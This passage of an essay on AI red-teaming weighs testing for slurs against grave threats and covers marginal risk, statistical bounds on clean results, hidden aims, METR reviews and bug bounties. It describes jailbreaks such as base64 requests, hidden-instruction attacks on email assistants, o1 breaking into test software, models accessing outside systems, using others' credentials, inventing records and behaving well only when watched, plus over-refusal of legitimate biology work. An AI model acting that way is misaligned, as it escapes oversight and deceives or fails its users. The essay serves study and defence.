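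Testers can deal with some of this by repeating the test. In the image-generator case, they sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people's genders by hand. If, hypothetically, 45 of the 50 pictures of a secretary showed a woman, a standard calculation would put the true rate between about 79% and 96%, with 95% confidence. The team would still have to decide whether the rate should be half, the share of real secretaries who are women, or some other figure. It would also have to decide how much a stereotyped picture matters compared with a stolen file.

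A skeptic could therefore reply that the threat model includes ordinary users without setting how much time to spend on them. A manager who has to choose between a flaw with a clear severity rating and a bias that people argue about will probably choose the flaw. The skeptic is right about the framework, but a harm can be large even if it is hard to measure, and the same objection would count against testing for biological weapons, whose likelihood nobody can measure either.

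The older red-teaming tradition can help testers find these harms. Singh and colleagues describe the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that a plan has already failed and works out what could have caused it. Testers of a legal chatbot might imagine a tenant who missed a court date because of the chatbot, then look for questions and answers that could have led to that, without having to imagine an attacker. The team would still need usage records or repeated tests to learn how common each possible failure is.

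### A company that can't control its chatbot

The writer Scott Alexander made a different argument in an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He described a game in which an AI company trains its chatbot never to say anything offensive, journalists trick it into saying it loves racism, and the company promises to do better. He argued that, whether people think preventing this is vital or silly, OpenAI cared a great deal about it, had some of the smartest people in the field working on it, and still failed.

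The argument has four steps:

1. A company badly wants to prevent a behavior that is easy to describe.
2. It uses the best methods it has, and users get around them.
3. It has no better method in reserve for behaviors that matter more.
4. Nobody should therefore rely on it to prevent those behaviors either.

The third step connects failures like slurs to catastrophic ones. Alexander reported that people at the companies freely admitted they had no better method ready. MIRI supports the same step with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote that current training methods depend on human supervision and would not scale to AI systems much smarter than people.

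OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The first of Alexander's three reasons to doubt it was that it worked poorly. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if someone wrote the request in base64, a way computers encode text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If that pattern held, ten rounds would cut the rate about a thousandfold, from one answer in 1,000 to roughly one in a million. A chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would still fail on about 100 of them.

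The second reason was that success at one training goal could undermine another. Trainers want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, but ChatGPT gave a false answer to a question about the average heights of men and women, apparently because the true one sounded offensive. The third reason was that a sufficiently capable later model might behave well only while people were watching.

Others have since repeated the argument. A Lawfare article from ChatGPT's early period reported that it was not very difficult to turn the chatbot into a bigot, and that ChatGPT recited standards it could not enforce when asked about this weakness. MIRI's later memo begins with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make a series of antisemitic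 remarks. Musk tried changing the instructions, then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. MIRI attributes such episodes to the automated training process that produces these models. Nobody writes their behavior line by line, and developers can only patch problems by trial and error.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the alarming things Microsoft's Bing chatbot said to users in its early days, and advised readers not to take a model's answers too seriously when someone had asked it directly how it felt. A chatbot that plays a villain because a user has spent an hour setting up the role is, in a sense, following instructions. Grok's case is harder to dismiss this way because xAI itself gave the instruction and didn't want the result.

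A more general reply comes from computer security, where nobody expects perfect control. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Testers therefore learn little from one more successful jailbreak. Companies can still make jailbreaks harder, ideally until an attack costs more than the attacker could gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect hidden-instruction attacks to be largely contained eventually, as engineers have done with buffer overflows, a type of memory error that was a widespread problem in the early 2000s. On this view, red teams should report how much time and skill a jailbreak took, which is more informative than whether they eventually managed one.

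That reply holds for attackers who care about cost, but not for a model that misbehaves without an attacker. Alexander had already granted most of it, predicting that OpenAI would "probably solve its immediate PR problem" and might reach the usual level of computer security, where intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break in but everyone else uses the product as intended. Alexander wrote that the approach would fail once a single failure could be disastrous, or once a model behaved well only under observation.

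A company's failure to prevent slurs is evidence that it has poor control over its model, but success may not be evidence of good control, since the company may only have patched the prompts that people reported. Experiments can address the separate question of whether training against offensive answers makes a model safer in other ways. The argument from control therefore gives red teams a reason to keep testing for slurs, as an easy way to detect poor control, but it doesn't make the slurs themselves a priority. Alexander wanted the people who object to racist chatbots and the people who fear killer robots to join forces, because neither group can get what it wants until companies know how to control their models.

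### What experts leave off the list

The fourth argument concerns who writes the list of threats. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, note that most people who can run expert red-teaming exercises at scale work for AI companies. Such teams may prefer the company's categories of harm to the ones its users would name, and they may not be diverse enough to notice what is missing. General lists of harms also fit poorly with the norms of the places where people use a product. Kennedy and colleagues propose large public exercises run with governments, and describe three from late 2024:

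- In an online exercise with the US standards agency NIST, 457 people enrolled, and any adult living in the United States could join. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.
- At CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers in that exercise attacked office software that four model owners had submitted.
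- In an exercise led by Singapore's media regulator, participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

The argument for public participation would be stronger if Kennedy and colleagues had reported how many failures the volunteers found that company teams had missed. The public also had less say than the term "public participation" suggests. NIST's program chose the three scenarios, and the conference testers worked from six categories in an existing list of risks, although the organizers asked them to judge how useful the list was. Singh and colleagues similarly complain that public events let people test systems companies have already built but give them no part in shaping new ones.

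Volunteers can't judge every kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed specialists to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, while another AI model could reliably recognize hate speech or explicit sexual content. A member of the public may be the best person to notice that a joke is cruel in their own language, but is unlikely to know whether a laboratory protocol would work. Public exercises are therefore better used to add to an expert's list of harms than to replace it.

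### The distraction argument

Bender and Hanna go further and argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. They wrote after hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, companies use such warnings to steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Their later book, as Horgan summarizes it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, adds that stories of doom are also advertising, because they imply that the product has extraordinary powers. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted remarks to the BBC about environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

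Part of the 2023 article is out of date. It said that language models cannot reason and treated rogue machines as a fantasy. MIRI describes a real incident, though one far less serious than extinction. In a 2024 hacking test, the target server failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 model broke into the software running the test and got the answer from there.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their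 concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, these headlines did lower people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

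Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find little evidence that talk of extinction has caused politicians to neglect present harms. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also argue that attention to one kind of harm doesn't always reduce attention to the other, though they grant that some trade-offs exist. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

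People who fear catastrophe may even need to talk about visible harms to keep the public engaged. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

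The distraction argument is stronger inside a red team than in public opinion because testers have limited hours, whereas a legislature can pass a deepfake law and a catastrophic-risk law in the same year. It applies to time spent on slurs as much as to time spent on bioweapons. Gillespie and colleagues say that plenty of red-teaming efforts focus more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on tangible concerns, but they give no figures. Most of the 104 papers counted by Feffer and colleagues dealt only with disputed risks such as hate speech, so there is little sign that existential risks have crowded out the visible ones in published research.

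## The case that neither kind of test shows a model to be safe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most test results can't show how dangerous a model is, because the danger depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and what defenses they meet. This challenges both teams that test for slurs and teams that test for bioweapons, since both expect their results to show how dangerous a model is. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, so it challenges people who test for grave threats at least as much as people who test for embarrassing harms.

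### An email the model cannot judge

Their main example is phishing. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person. A company might respond by training its model to refuse. They think this can't work, for the following reasons:

1. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It might mention an urgent deadline on the reader's project and ask the reader to open an attachment.
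2. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link.
3. The person who asks for the email doesn't have to show the model either of these.
4. A criminal and a marketing manager can therefore send the model the same request, and nothing in it tells them apart.
5. To refuse every criminal, the model would have to refuse to write emails for anyone.

The criminal in this example doesn't need a jailbreak, so better protection against jailbreaks wouldn't help. A red team could spend weeks confirming that a model refuses requests containing the word "phishing", and criminals would leave the word out.

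Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern with biological weapons and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, which students and drug researchers also ask. A propagandist could ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterward. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the impact of false ones.

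A model that lacks the context will help some criminals and turn away some honest users. Tests that count only refusals miss the mistake of turning away honest users. Anthropic made a related point in November 2026, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well on a refusal test while failing to direct a person in crisis to human help.

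Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work no matter who or what wrote the email. Like Wang and colleagues, they also favor reviewing an account's whole history, which a company can compare with an attack that has already happened. They consider this far easier than judging each request as it comes in.

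They admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train a model to refuse requests for them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorized is another exception. They also think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and hidden instructions. They exclude bad legal and medical advice from it, and say studying the model makes sense there. The essay is therefore a weak objection to testing whether a chatbot misleads a tenant about a court date, and a much stronger one to claiming that a model is safe to release because it refused to help with crimes.

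### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor say red teams shouldn't ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Like Sinha and colleagues, they recommend measuring the marginal risk a model adds. They would compare the model with older models and other technology, and account for any defenses already in place.

Suppose mail filters stop 99% of phishing emails, and a new model lets criminals send 200,000 emails instead of 100,000. About 2,000 emails get through instead of 1,000. If the new emails are no more persuasive than the old ones, the marginal risk is the harm done by the extra 1,000. A red team that reported only that the model can write phishing emails could not tell this case from one with no filters.

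Narayanan and Kapoor had helped develop a framework for applying this idea to open models, which anyone can download and run. They found that the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection, in which a model searches software for security flaws, but substantial for intimate images made without a person's consent. One likely reason is that software companies can search their own code with the same tools and fix what they find, while a person in a fake nude picture has no comparable remedy.

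According to this analysis, fake nudes added more harm to the world in 2024 than help with hacking did. The result doesn't quite match either camp's list, since help with hacking sounds like a grave threat and fake nudes sound like the kind of scandal that a company's publicity department worries about.

The essay originally listed intimate images as another exception to its thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture consented. A company can still have its model refuse all nude images, and they think this is often worthwhile, because the world loses much less from that rule than from a ban on writing emails. So refusing everyone can be sensible even when a model lacks context, depending on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much useful work they block.

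### Red teaming as early warning

They propose that red teams instead find out what new things adversaries can do with the best models. Their example is a complete cyberattack, in which an AI system gathers information from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals data and hides the traces. Defenders would need to know early if models became able to do all of this.

Such a test needs testers who try hard to build a working attack, which raises ethical problems that cybersecurity has long faced. The results would also need to reach people other than the model's developer. If a red team discovered that a model could hold a persuasive political conversation for weeks, for example, the developer might have no fix to make, but social media platforms would need the warning to get better at detecting bot accounts.

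Cullen (2024) replied two months later, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written that testing and training models was not useless. But Cullen's point matters most for the gravest threats, because defenses against a new pathogen may come too late, whereas mail filters give defenders a second chance to stop a phishing email.

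The facts behind two of the essay's premises about what models can do have also changed since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was easy to find online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological uplift, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do such work, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. His statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, defended the company's record, but it describes restrictions that lost Anthropic customers.

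The low rating for hacking is also out of date. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. Updating the rating would require repeating the 2024 comparison with models like these and including what defenders can now do with them.

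The newer models may also have more context. An agent that carries out a whole phishing attack has to handle the fake login page as well as the email, which gives it more reason to refuse. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts or models, so the original argument holds, but less strongly.

Anthropic's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the drawbacks of refusing requests. Amodei wrote that even after months of work on its filters, the company has to block many legitimate biology requests to catch nearly all the dangerous ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise models that allow more. Anthropic considers the tradeoff worthwhile, much as other companies do with nude images. It also did something close to what the essay recommended when it gave the Mythos models first to a limited set of partners so they could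 strengthen their defenses.

Testing a model alone can't show whether its filters are working in the product that people use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

### What a clean result proves

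A test for help with bioweapons can make a model look safe without showing that it is, just as a test for slurs can. Suppose a company sends its model 520 requests for such help, the model refuses them all, and the company announces the result. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on how rare dangerous failures are and how rare they need to be.

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it gets through *n* independent attempts without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. This 95% upper bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

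If a red team sends 600 emails with hidden instructions to the office assistant that reads email, and no file leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. If criminals send the company 10,000 such emails a year, that result is compatible with as many as 50 leaks a year.

The bound also covers only attempts like the ones the team made. If all 600 emails hid their instructions in white text, the bound doesn't apply to instructions in a calendar invitation. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, the team would need to make about three million attempts without a single success.

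*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to eight widely used sets of safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the most cited, has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 174. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a known failure rate would complete a test with no failures.

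| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would therefore pass the 520-prompt test more often than not. But someone who made 1,000 similar attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and banned them first.

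Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a regulator starts out thinking that failure rates of one in 100 and one in 200 are equally likely, 520 clean attempts should move the odds to about 14 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result moves the odds to only about 1.3 to 1. For rates around one in 100,000, it hardly moves them.

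This gives tests for common harms an advantage that the grave-threat camp tends to overlook. If a chatbot insults one user in 100, a few hundred prompts can provide good evidence that a new version has improved, while the same number of prompts about a very rare catastrophic failure would provide almost none. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured the rate well. But for failures that are that rare, Kaur thinks companies should stop building larger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence.

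Testers can prove that a model is able to produce a harmful output by reproducing the failure, but they can't prove that it is unable to, however many attempts fail to produce it.

### Attempts like those the testers made

Real tests usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would, because test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur estimates that if prompts come in groups of 25 with even a modest correlation within each group, the set provides only as much evidence as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size. The 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150.

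The test prompts may also differ from what people send. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, using two measures of similarity. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real messages came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the tests.

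Some harms never get into a test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) responds to reports that automated red teaming finds more failures than people do, and at lower cost. Those comparisons measure how thoroughly an attacker searches for harms that developers have already listed, so even the best attacker won't reveal a harm that isn't on the list. In a current open model, Gaikwad found harmful responses to prompts in other languages that English tests had missed.

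Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for its own incidents. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorized access. In August, while collecting material for an outside reviewer, it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity. The wider search is much better evidence, but it too covers only the records Anthropic had and the signs it looked for.

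Kaur's results are more encouraging about tests by skilled human attackers. An expert changes tactics after each reply, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one attempt, even if it includes 100 messages. But one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to raise the odds as much.

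If a campaign would break 90% of acceptable models as well as 90% of unacceptable ones, its failure is no evidence of which kind the team was attacking. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a test informative. Red teams also need to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to check that they would have found it. Kaur says that companies routinely build such models but almost never report how the campaigns did against them.

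Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are nearly worthless, and asks companies to report exactly what each result supports. Kaur found only one result in nine public reports from AI developers that gave the exact numbers of both failures and attempts. Outside audits won't necessarily solve this. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety tests on two models in *Auditing the Audit*, and found that hidden details of the software could produce the audit's conclusions. None of their results met the standard they had set for confirmation.

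### Hidden aims

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. That assumption is doubtful for the threat that worries some researchers most, a model with aims its developers don't know about. As Alexander warned, such a model might behave well only while people were watching, and sending it more prompts would then add little evidence that it was safe.

Seth and Sankarapu's central argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) is that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Red teamers see only what the model does, so their tests can measure a bias or show that a dangerous ability is present, but they can't show that a hidden aim is absent.

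Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for safety claims that rest on such evidence. A claim is fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They compare it with the "audit gap", the difference between the access to a model that outside checkers need to get the evidence a rule requires and the access they have. Checkers can usually question a model and read documents about it, but they might need to examine its internal workings to verify a claim about hidden aims.

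OpenAI partly agrees. Its *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. The company therefore also monitors its models at work and gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehavior. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

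OpenAI also found, unexpectedly, that awareness of a test can make models behave worse. Models that often tried to work out what a test was for respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But the researchers could compare only the behavior they observed, so their results can't rule out a model that successfully hides a seriously harmful aim.

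Supporters of testing point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without complete proof of safety. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand much better how those products fail than how AI models do, and that physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. They accept ordinary testing for narrower claims, such as how biased a model is.

As a remedy, they propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, probes would produce many false alarms if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive. Among a million responses, a probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones,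 and someone would have to review every flagged response.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that evidence from inside a model could prove just as fragile, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would therefore require several kinds of internal evidence to agree, and would start with a voluntary trial. If that fails, they want governments to stop asking companies to support claims that nobody can check.

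### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic tried to make this kind of case in detail in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which considers whether misalignment in its models, meaning aims or behavior the company didn't intend, could lead to a catastrophe. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

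METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

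The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about an earlier model, had already made part of their criticism, raising the concern that awareness of being tested weakened the results.

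If risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the early-warning testing that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed becomes more important, because that reason will no longer hold once models are capable enough. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI systems that speed up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

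For that work, METR saw far more of Anthropic's private data, but the public can't check most of what it relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and those conclusions may well be right, but for anyone outside the two organizations they are still fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's sense.

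## What testers and companies are rewarded for finding

METR could examine Anthropic's private evidence only because Anthropic agreed. Most testers similarly depend on an employer, a contest organizer or an academic reviewer, who decides how much time they have and which findings count. Testers tend to look for whatever those people reward.

### Where researchers have looked

Published research gives a rough idea of where the effort has gone. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers and found that 69 studied only disputed ("dissentive") risks, 19 studied only risks that people agree about ("consentive"), and 14 studied both. The other two set out to define the harms from scratch.

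Whether people agree about a risk is a poor guide to how large it is. The dissentive group includes hate speech, bomb-making instructions, sexual images and a request for a plan to destroy humanity, while the consentive group includes insecure code and text for phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably move phishing emails to the dissentive group, since they see nothing wrong with such an email apart from what it links to.

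The bomb question became a standard test because researchers with a new jailbreak need a request that models normally refuse, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the answer would help a bomber. Feffer and colleagues note that the information is on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. But many developers say their models must not give it out, so an attack that gets an answer proves that the safeguards are brittle. The companies' lists of forbidden topics can therefore determine what outside academics test for.

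A newer count had a different result. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 260 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. They found that researchers, like companies, tend to concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most recorded incidents involve harmful content. The counts may differ because Feffer and colleagues searched for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", which would bring up many papers about forbidden outputs, while security conferences attract papers about technical attacks. Neither team sorted papers by how much damage a failure would do, so the counts don't show whether researchers neglect grave threats.

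### Short sessions and easy harms

Testers who are short of time look for harms they can find quickly. Feffer and colleagues wrote that crowdworkers stuck to easy harms when attacking Anthropic's language models for a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. Ganguli's team released all 38,961 attacks to help others test their own models.

Suppose a worker needs five minutes to get an insult out of a model and three hours to get a stranger's home address. In a 40-minute session, the worker can collect eight insults and no addresses, and the results will make insults look like the model's main problem. Anyone who reuses the attacks will test other models for much the same harms. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated red teaming, where the software that flags bad answers was trained on older collections of offensive chat and detects only certain kinds of offense.

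More time might help. None of the six exercises they examined gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. They think this combination could produce more varied findings, but experts would have to help judge the results.

The 2023 contest at DEF CON put a much larger crowd under the same pressure. Some 2,200 people had about 50 minutes each, which is enough time to trick a chatbot but not to learn how often the trick works. The next year, according to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the organizers instead asked nearly 500 participants to improve the evaluations that developers use on a model, and the model's makers gave feedback on the submissions. The organizers paid $7,850 to 48 people, an average of about $164, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

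Sven Cattell, who ran both contests, writes in the Almanack that a good report explains a flaw and gives statistical proof that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation the product is meant for. By that standard, evidence that a model insults one customer in 200 could be worth far more than a screenshot of one slur. It favors flaws that recur, whether they are embarrassing or grave. Cattell thought participants had written better tests on security topics than the existing ones.

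The Almanack's chapter "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" complains that "a collection of great hacks" has not made AI systems secure. Cattell argues that the public can't properly red-team a model when the documents explaining what it should do are fragmented and contain inadequate evaluations. He would start with a model's uses and restrictions rather than a list of harms, and would adapt the disclosure programs that software companies already run.

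This verdict doesn't favor either camp. A company that writes down what its product is for may reasonably decide that toxic language matters most, as the maker of a children's tutor probably would. The verdict comes from people who run a hacker conference and want companies to pay hackers. They don't compare the flaws found in the two contests.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, so its rules show which failures a company will pay them to find. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as conventional security flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google introduced in October 2025. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the version of Copilot for personal accounts.

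In the rules, "prompt injection" means slipping instructions into what a model reads, like the hidden instruction in the office email.

| Program | What it pays for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data; other materially harmful acts by agents; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information; ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, including those that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine |
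| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data (up to $20,000), leak sensitive data (up to $15,000) or copy a model's parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injections as a category of content problem |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws worth $250 to $30,000, including prompt injections that expose another user's data | Harmful content, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker |

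In the office example, the tester who found the email leak might earn a reward under rules like these, but the one who coaxed out the slur would not. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge, that companies care only about embarrassing outputs.

But a company may leave slurs out of its bounty even if it thinks they matter. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wants people to report harmful content through the feedback button in each product. The button records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety staff need to diagnose and retrain the model. Google (2023) had already excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from its bounty and pointed to a separate reporting channel. Users and journalists also report offensive outputs without payment, so a company has little reason to pay for these reports.

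Payment can also attract more reports than a company can read. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that its main bounty program now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. In October, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source program after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones. A bounty for slurs would presumably attract even more reports, since almost anyone can try to provoke a chatbot.

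The excluded content includes grave harms as well as embarrassing ones. Microsoft uses a single list of content problems for all its AI systems, which includes slurs, unfair treatment of minorities, encouragement of suicide, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It doesn't rate their severity and decides only whether each report is within scope for investigation. For weapons, it checks whether the information is already public, which is a simple test of marginal risk. Microsoft welcomes reports about content, but the Copilot bounty doesn't normally pay for them, so a researcher who gets weapons instructions out of Copilot may earn no more than one who gets an insult.

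OpenAI has a separate, private program that rewards testers for finding one of these graver harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000, more than any award listed in the table. Applicants have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes it harder for the public to learn what they find. The challenge also tests whether someone can get past the safeguards, not whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

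The rules can exclude serious attacks by accident. OpenAI requires an agent hijacking to work at least 50% of the time, which keeps its staff from investigating flukes. But a hidden instruction that worked 10% of the time would leak files about 1,000 times if a criminal put it in 10,000 emails.

Companies are more consistent about accepting reports of threats to their own property. Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 18% of the vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws, and 36% had no public channel for reporting any flaw. Among the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. By comparison, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 45% harmful outputs and 27% jailbreaks. Model theft harms the company first, but it can also endanger the public because a thief can remove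 the model's safeguards.

Payments may also favor conventional flaws over AI ones. In Microsoft's program, a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code can earn $30,000, while an entry in the prompt injection category can earn at most $8,000. But across the industry, Piao and colleagues found nine cases where AI flaws earned higher rewards and four where conventional flaws did, though these numbers are very small.

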